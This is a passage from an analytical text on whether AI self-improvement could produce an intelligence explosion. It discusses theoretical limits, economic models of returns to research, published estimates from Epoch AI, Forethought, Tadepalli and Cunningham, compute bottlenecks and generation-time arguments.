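Yampolskiy collected many of the limits that critics have suggested would apply to any self-improving program. Some tasks have a best possible answer, so a program that plays perfect checkers can't get better at it. Other programs quickly run out of improvements. A compiler that makes programs faster might speed itself up by 20% on the first attempt and 3% on the second, then soon find nothing more to do. For this compiler, *k* in the earlier comparison with falling dominoes is about 0.15, and the total gain is about 24%.

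The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proved a more general result. Suppose a program works in complete isolation and each version writes the next. Anyone could recreate version *n* by running the original program for *n* rounds, so a full description of that version needs only the original program and the number *n*, which adds just seven digits for the millionth version. In this sense the program learns almost nothing, because the information it contains grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

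However, a short description can specify great ability. "Try every possible line of play and choose the best" describes a perfect chess player, but no computer could finish the search. A program can become far more useful by finding a fast way to do what it could already do in principle. Mahoney's result also doesn't cover a program that reads new material or runs experiments, because such a program gains information from outside.

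Other obstacles concern proof. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a property such as high intelligence. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent mathematical system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that relied on such a system might therefore be unable to prove that a successor using the same reasoning was trustworthy.

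Developers of trained models avoid both problems because they don't require proof. They test a new model on a large sample of tasks and keep it if it does better. This is enough to make progress but gives much less assurance of safety. Yampolskiy warns that errors too subtle for tests to detect could build up over many generations, until a system misjudged its successors or broke down. The theorems are therefore a stronger reason to raise the estimate of the transition risk *q* than to conclude that seed AI is difficult.

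Yampolskiy also outlined a short proof that a program can't deliberately make itself more capable. If a program can rewrite itself into one that solves a problem, it could already solve that problem, because the rewriting is part of the solution. But this only redefines ability to include everything a program might learn. By that definition, AlphaGo Zero was already a superhuman Go player before its training began.

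He acknowledged that the real upper limits are probably very far away, and that a program could reach them and still seem superintelligent to us. These results apply to any kind of AI, so the success of large models neither confirms nor refutes them. They show that self-improvement must end somewhere, but whether seed AI could arrive in time depends on whether self-improvement would end below the level needed to protect humanity.

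### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He thought a mind's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and the culture it grows up in. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive on the sea floor, and children who grow up without human company do not develop ordinary human abilities. Most of what people can do comes from tools, books and other people. No single human has designed a mind greater than their own, and Chollet saw no reason why a single AI would. He thought civilisation as a whole might do it, but no faster than civilisation normally advances.

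The brain matters as well as its surroundings, since chimpanzees that grew up in human homes never learned to talk as children do. Chollet's argument also assumes that an AI would have to work alone, but companies give AI systems the same papers, software and computers that their engineers use, and run many copies that can work together. If improvements come from civilisation as a whole, AI can take over more and more of that work.

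Large models fit part of Chollet's view very well, since most of their abilities come from what people have written. They fit less well with his claim that all intelligence is specialised, because the same model can discuss medicine, write software and translate poetry. He could reply that these are all human tasks, and that a model trained on human writing is a specialist in them. That definition of specialised is so broad that it is hard to think of an AI that would prove him wrong.

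Chollet argued, more testably, that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it has advanced at a roughly constant rate while the number of scientists has grown enormously. He expected the same of AI. But a constant rate of discovery is hard to define, and the growing workforce in his example consists of people, who take decades to raise and train, whereas companies can copy an AI researcher in minutes if they have the computing power to run it.

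David Thorstad, who questioned whether AI would bring lasting safety, also argues against an intelligence explosion. He thinks it is an extraordinary claim that AI will improve faster and faster until it far exceeds human ability, so supporters of the claim need strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect progress to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and physical resources run out. Ability also tends to grow less than proportionally with computing power.

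He disputes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if people can build an AI slightly better than themselves, that AI should be able to build one slightly better again, and enough generations should produce superintelligence. Chalmers recognised that this assumes greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence. If each AI is 10% better than the last, the fiftieth generation is over a hundred times as capable as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no AI is ever more than about 21% better than the original, even though each is better than its maker.

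Thorstad is right that the possibility of improvement doesn't show that an explosion would follow. His reasons for expecting a slowdown are also plausible. Experience with large models supports the last of them, because developers have had to multiply computing power to get fairly steady gains on many tests. But whether progress looks slow can depend on how it is measured. A test score can't go above 100%, so it has to level off, while the length of the tasks a model can complete might keep doubling. Researchers have not agreed on a unit of intelligence that would settle which measure is better.

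His argument also sets a stricter standard than necessary, because seed AI doesn't have to improve without limit to protect humanity from engineered viruses or nuclear war. An acceleration that died out after a few years could be enough if it first carried AI well beyond human ability, but it could also cause the disaster that MIRI fears.

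## Whether better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of research

Economists have studied something like the complexity brake for decades, and they have an equation for it. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research adds to a country's technology:

growth rate of *A* = θ*I*^λ / *A*^β.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort (usually the number of researchers) and θ is a constant. In work on AI, *A* is usually algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods achieve the same result with half the computing power.

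The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers repeat what others are doing. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 2 and the team stays the same, technology's growth rate falls to a quarter each time technology doubles.

A team of fixed size therefore makes slower and slower progress. If research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually does too, at λ/β times that rate. Cumulative effort then grows as fast as yearly effort, so λ/β equals the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is 0.5, for example, research effort has to quadruple for technology to double.

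### When AI does the research

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what happens to the equation when AI replaces the human researchers. The amount of AI labour is the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by efficiency, *A*, because a method that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting *CA* in place of *I* gives

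growth rate of *A* = θ*C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

A rise in efficiency now has two opposite effects on later progress. It enlarges the AI workforce, and it uses up the easier ideas. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1. It slows down if *r* is below 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, but that quantity also has its threshold at 1.)

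Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each further doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, and the workforce doing it is twice as large. If *r* is 0.7, the work is multiplied by 2.7, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the second takes about 16 months. If *r* is 1.3, the work is multiplied by 1.7, so each doubling takes about 15% less time than the last, and the second takes about 10 months.

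| Doubling of efficiency | Months, *r* = 0.7 | Months, *r* = 1 | Months, *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 16.2 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 3rd | 21.7 | 12 | 8.7 |
| 4th | 29.3 | 12 | 7.4 |
| 5th | 39.4 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 119 | 60 | 45 |

In the last column the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than seven years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since something missing from the equation would prevent it, such as a limit on how short the generation time can get. He also shows that the infinity depends on the exact form of the equation. If *A* grew at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, progress would still be faster than exponential but would never become infinite in a finite time.

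Duplicated work leaves the threshold at *r* = 1 but makes progress speed up or slow down more gradually. With λ at 0.5 and *r* at 1.3, each doubling takes only 8% less time than the last.

AI is still useful as a researcher when *r* is below 1. In the first column, efficiency rises 32-fold in ten years without any new people or chips. If computing power also keeps growing, efficiency eventually grows *r*/(1 − *r*) times as fast as computing power. With *r* at 0.7 and computing power growing by 20% a year, efficiency grows by about 47% a year, compared with the 14% it would grow with a human workforce expanding by 20% a year. The AI workforce multiplies the growth rate achieved with the human workforce by 1/(1 − *r*), the same formula that gave the total for the falling dominoes.

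Below the threshold, fast progress lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for more computing power. But an *r* of 0.9 with steady investment might protect humanity from other dangers as soon as an *r* of 1.1 without it.

### Estimates from economics and software

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues did roughly this for the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

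From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so research effort rose nearly thirty-fold while productivity rose only two and a half times. The ratio of the two growth rates is 0.27. Bloom's group used a slightly different method and got 0.32. If AI research were like this, the loop would be far below the threshold.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted a version of Jones's equation with random fluctuations to the same data and got about 0.25. They also found that productivity and research effort rose together so smoothly that the 67 yearly figures are worth only about three independent ones for telling λ and β apart. The fit could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside this data.

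Software is probably a better guide to AI than the whole economy, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls it arguably the closest proxy. Erdil and his co-authors studied Stockfish, a free chess program, using the ratings of its versions from 2013 to 2024. They treated a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a true value slightly above 1 would not be surprising.

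In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) modelled results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That sixfold range carries over to any estimate of *r* based on it.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated *r* at 1 to 4 by comparing how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with the growth in research effort. Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 in a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They guessed that there was about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more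 than ten years into less than one. Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for vision and language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

| Source | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and co-authors | American productivity | 0.32 | not given |
| Erdil and colleagues | American productivity | 0.25 | about 0.14–0.36 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
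| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The ranges for American productivity and chess are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors, and the productivity range assumes that λ is above zero.

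The software figures are much higher than those for the whole economy, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Each range reflects only the uncertainty included in the estimate, and the choice of what to count can matter more. For chess, a researcher could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count grows faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort means a lower *r*. Leaving out an important input makes *r* too high, for example if a researcher credits all the progress to extra staff when developers also had far more computing power for experiments.

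Efficiency is also hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the progress may have come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few methods that work best in very large training runs.

### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

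In Jones's equation, research effort is a single total, so enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, if an AI can't do some part of the job, running more copies of it doesn't make up for that.

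Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, splits AI research into many tasks that must all be done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power and staff.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. With *L* researchers and a share α of tasks open to AI, even unlimited AI labour can't raise research output above

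*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is then about six times what the staff could do alone. At 90% of tasks it is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the ceiling rises, but the same chips have to cover more and more tasks and the AI workforce never grows.

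Tadepalli estimates a return for each requirement, and both returns have to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the ordinary *r*, which here is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running AI models at a fixed score on a science test. That average is 0.92 a year in logarithmic units, or about 2.5-fold. Staff grew by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold, so the efficiency return is 1.07.

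To measure AI capability, Tadepalli uses results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

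A longer horizon opens more tasks to AI, but how many more depends on how much research time goes into long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from the times people took on METR's own test tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The exponent behind that figure is 1.31, so the capability return is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45,

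allowing for rounding. The 0.39 is 1 − σ. In words, doubling cumulative research raises the ceiling on output about 11-fold.

| Return | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied all the inputs. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

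The capability return looks comfortably high but rests on little data. The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 METR tasks, the ones with measured times that took people more than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour lowers the exponent to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. With the original exponent, the return is about 1.3 if σ is zero, meaning that extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage on another. With both changes, the return is only about 0.5.

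The efficiency return depends just as much on which estimates go into the average. The estimate based on the cost of running models is 1.36. One of the other three, which counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs, is about 0.1.

### A calibration that falls below the threshold

A month earlier, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, had concluded that the loop was probably still too weak to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

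(returns to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency).

They use a value of exactly 1 for the returns to research, because by their figures both algorithmic efficiency and research effort tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Judging by past models, doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

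The remaining quantity is how much more research gets done for each extra point, which has to be about 15% to keep the loop going. Cunningham and his co-authors had almost no direct evidence, so they made a rough calculation from two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

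The three quantities multiply to about 0.56, so a doubling of efficiency leads to about 48% more research effort, when it needs to lead to 100% more. The true increase is probably smaller, since staff very likely overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one input to research.

### Why the two papers differ

The two papers disagree mainly about how much a more efficient AI adds to research. Their figures for the returns to research explain almost none of the disagreement, since one uses 1 and the other 1.07. In his efficiency return, Tadepalli assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the supply of AI labour, and his capability return suggests that AI takes over tasks fast enough for that labour to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues start from staff reports from a company where people still did much of the work.

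The papers also cover different periods. Tadepalli works out what happens in the long run if recent trends in automation continue, whereas Cunningham's group averages over the recent past. Both could be right, since the loop might be too weak today but become strong enough once AI can do most research tasks.

The effect may have become strong enough without the average showing it. If staff had become only 1.1 times as productive over the first 8 of the 16 points and about 3.6 times as productive over the last 8, the average gain would still be 9% a point, but the gain over the last 8 would be about 18% a point. Cunningham and his co-authors think the effect is growing.

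Their result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper lists several published estimates besides the threefold figure it uses. In the next table, only this rate changes from their calculation.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Returns to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 0.21 |
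| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, main estimate | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 1.18 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, even that estimate would give 0.59, too low for the loop to sustain itself. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless algorithms improved much faster as a result, the returns to research have fallen.

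Tadepalli's capability return may be too high. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a model that passes them may do worse on the vaguer problems that come up in a laboratory. METR has also tested how well AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements quickly but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, while people kept making progress as spending rose. If AI agents stop finding improvements that soon, doubling the amount of AI labour helps much less than doubling the number of people.

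However, Tadepalli also leaves out an effect that could make the loop stronger. An AI that chose research directions better than any human might improve everything else the laboratory did, but his model counts it only as a more efficient worker on that one task. The model also never reaches full automation and leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Acceleration that stays narrow or stops early

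A loop above the threshold can later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, making the first a million times more efficient only about doubles the efficiency of the whole system, because the second still needs as much computing power as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the second algorithm too.

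AI could also get better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Research on algorithms suits AI because a computer can check the results quickly. Designing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people involves slower tests and many things that no computer can check. An acceleration confined to software might therefore meet the definition of self-sustaining improvement without providing the protection that the race argument needs. The acceleration could spread to other fields, though, if the AI discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

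### What would narrow the range

In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes a year and λ is 1, a 32-fold gain in efficiency takes 2.6 years if *r* is 2.52 and 51 years if *r* is 0.45. These values are the ends of Tadepalli's interval for the efficiency return, so his evidence is compatible both with runaway AI progress within a few years and with AI that soon needs outside help to make much progress. Since the main estimate is only 7% above the threshold, small errors in the data can also move it below.

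Even if we knew *r* exactly, we would not know how much work remains before AI supplies most of the research labour. The value of *r* is also a historical average, and the next few doublings may be harder or easier than the last few.

The most useful disclosure would be how quickly leading developers are improving efficiency. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both requirements hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. The two requirements never held together in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but did 85% of the time in the fastest fifth.

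Companies could supply that figure by publishing how much computing power each new generation of methods needs to reach the same scores, with separate figures for training a model and running it. They would have to test small models as well as large ones to find out whether the gains depend on ever-larger training runs. The figures would be far more useful if companies also published their spending on staff, experiments and AI labour for the same months. Tadepalli had to divide efficiency growth from April 2024 to November 2025 by staff growth measured from late 2022.

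The least certain part of Cunningham's calculation is how much research a better AI adds, and disclosing past trends would not reveal it. A company could find out by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing their progress on real projects with the same computing power. It could also vary the number of researchers and the computing power to see how far each can replace the other, but Cunningham's group expects that to be expensive. They suggest varying the amount of AI labour as a cheaper substitute, or asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. Companies would need to repeat any such test with each new model, because the effect has probably changed from one to the next.

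## Computing power and time as limits on self-improvement

Jones's equation counts only research labour. But a laboratory also has to test its ideas, because many changes that improve a small model do little for a large one, and every test occupies chips for hours or weeks. If AI supplied a million researchers overnight, they would have far more ideas than the laboratory's chips could test, and they would still have to wait for the results.

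### Ten times the researchers, the same machines

How much the newcomers could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well labour can replace the compute that experiments need. Tadepalli applied it to different research tasks instead. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra machines, just as extra bus drivers are useless without extra buses. The higher σ is, the more researchers can make up for missing machines, for example by planning their experiments better.

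Suppose labour and compute matter equally at first, and the laboratory then multiplies its researchers by *L* while keeping the same machines. In the formula economists usually use, research output is multiplied by

(½ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *L*. The last column of the table gives the ceiling, the output with unlimited labour.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with a million times the researchers | Ceiling |
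|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | about 320,000 | none |

A laboratory could hardly distinguish an elasticity of 0.71 from one of 1 by hiring ten times as many researchers, but the difference is enormous with a million times as many.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes an argument by Epoch AI that starts from an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power is the same in AI research, then no number of AI researchers, however brilliant, could make AI software improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Progress would then slow as the easier ideas ran out.

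### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They then looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula above implies

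ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

This baseline version gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which raw compute matters less than the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That version gave a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace compute at all.

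The answers differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment the size of the largest run costs a hundred times as much as before. Over the decade, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the baseline version, compute had become cheaper, so the growing share suggests that it can replace something else. The frontier-experiment version instead uses the price of a large experiment, which had risen, so the same spending suggests that the companies couldn't manage without such experiments.

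Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the baseline and frontier-experiment estimates. The baseline has better data, but if raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the frontier-experiment estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. When they used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

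Whitfill and Wu conclude that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If σ is below 1, progress with fixed compute can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think it fairly implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because a human team of fixed size could then set off an intelligence explosion too.

Compute limits self-improvement even at the threshold, where the supply of labour is unlimited. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research. Extra AI labour then adds only a third as much as it would if labour were the only input, so the returns to research, *r*, must be divided by three. Their central estimates of 1.26 for vision models and 1.89 for language models fall to 0.42 and 0.63,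 well below the level at which progress accelerates.

### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Forethought thinks that AI research depends less on compute than the manufacturing figures imply. AI researchers could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half the compute to train, a laboratory can train twice as many. The economic estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to machines changed only about twofold and the extra workers were no smarter than the existing ones. Forethought finds any ceiling below a tenfold speed-up implausible, and guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. Compute would then do little to limit progress until AI labour was about 100,000 times the human contribution.

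Forethought also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the global supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer frontier-sized experiments than it could ten years ago. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which suggests that such experiments aren't essential.

However, later evidence suggests that much of the measured improvement came from larger training runs. Ho and others had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which changes were responsible. They trained small models, removed modern features one at a time, and compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It reached an easy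 target with about an eighth of the LSTM's compute and a harder one with about a twenty-ninth.

Their results imply a total gain of about 3,360-fold when extended to the size of training runs in 2023. The transformer contributed 352-fold, a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7-fold, and the other changes they counted contributed only 2.6-fold. At the small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be just 20-fold. Algorithms would therefore have seemed to improve much more slowly if compute had been held fixed, and past progress in algorithms doesn't show that large experiments were unnecessary.

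Epoch AI thinks the finding is important but objects that it extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. AI had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better training data probably explains this more easily. An AI might be able to improve its data without larger training runs, although nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

Inventing an algorithm can also take far less compute than using it to full effect. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in the openly released models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, took, or with at most eight H100 chips. The transformer's inventors used one machine with eight older chips. These figures leave out failed experiments and later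 tests at larger scale, and the compute used in such experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at scale generally take the most compute to find and check, so the transformer may be unusual.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why this evidence could make an explosion seem either less or more likely. The evidence suggests slower progress with fixed compute. But larger data centres may allow algorithms that are useless in smaller ones, so AIs that take over research at a much larger scale might find much left to improve. The findings also affect MIRI's draft treaty to ban superintelligence, which notes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that fall depends largely on ever-larger training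 runs, a limit on their size would work for longer than the treaty's drafters feared.

Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. Ho, of Epoch AI, gives fairly similar odds of about 15% for software progress of that size.

### Work that has to happen in order

Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it still has to do the steps of each experiment in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and find ways to combine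 their results.

Only so many researchers can therefore work usefully at once. Better tools raise that limit. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer. If it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain, but almost nobody has studied how the limit would rise after that. He suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

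### Why faster growth need not become infinite

Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. But an improved AI can't help until someone has built it. Ord therefore follows the self-improvement loop round by round and separates the gain in each round from how long the round takes (the generation time).

Suppose each round of self-improvement takes one month and squares a measure of ability that starts at 2. The measure reaches 4, then 16, then 256, and after a year it has more than 1,200 digits. This is far faster than exponential growth. But if the time per round stays fixed, ability can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount.

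If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to 12 months. Infinitely many rounds fit into one year, so ability grows without limit within that year even if each round adds only one unit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a self-improvement loop in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work of making them faster. Twice the speed lets them do the same work in half the time, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. After four years, computing speed would be infinite. The calculation ignores the increasing difficulty of making faster chips, the time and money needed to build factories, and physical limits.

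Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, so larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Even generation times that fall towards zero can have an infinite sum. If round *n* takes 12/*n* months, for example, the first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. After ten years, the loop has run more than 12,000 times and a round takes about 40 minutes, but the total time still grows without limit as the rounds continue.

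In practice, each new generation of AI probably takes some minimum time to produce. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects that to bring little further improvement unless the model itself changes. Pretraining a new model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies retraining time and fixed compute as the two main obstacles to such an explosion, but argues that there are plausible ways around both.

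The two obstacles are connected. If a laboratory cuts a training run from three months to one without adding chips, the new model gets a third of the compute, so its algorithms have to be three times as efficient to match the longer run. If some of their advantage depends on large runs, as Gundlach and his co-authors found, they need a more than threefold advantage at the larger scale.

### From human pace to a plateau

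Ord thinks self-improvement might go through several phases. While people do the research, progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. It levels off as the AI approaches some ceiling.

Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles ability. If a round takes a year, ability doubles every year. If AI gradually cuts the time per round to a minimum of one month, the yearly gain rises to 4,096-fold and stays there until ability nears its ceiling. If the minimum is three months, the yearly gain rises only to 16-fold.

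Self-improvement may stop short of the best possible mind. Ord notes that even the best silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best neural network far below the best possible program. Training data may also lack information needed for some skills, such as knowledge that people rarely put into words. Forethought replies that software progress includes learning the same things from less data, so the amount of data need not set a fixed limit. Ord also thinks a weakness in the initial AI might stop self-improvement much earlier, so different starting systems could end at very different levels.

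The choice of measure can also make limited improvement look unlimited. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, but its score has only reached 100%. Similarly, even an infinite METR time horizon would show only that the AI was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests.

### A slower loop in the race

If compute limits what extra labour can achieve, AI progress may never become self-sustaining, but AI could still far surpass human ability in time. The next table uses the earlier race formula, with effort growing 5% a year and a background risk *h* of 1%. It assumes that from today AI multiplies research effort by six or by 32, roughly the ceilings for elasticities of 0.71 and 0.83, and that this multiplier never rises. *D* is the work still needed to reach systems far beyond human ability. Each entry gives the years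 until those systems arrive and the chance that they come first.

| Difficulty *D* | No AI help | AI multiplies effort by 6 | AI multiplies effort by 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 years, 70% | 12 years, 89% | 3 years, 97% |
| 10,000 | 124 years, 29% | 89 years, 41% | 56 years, 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 216 years, 11% | 181 years, 16% | 147 years, 23% |

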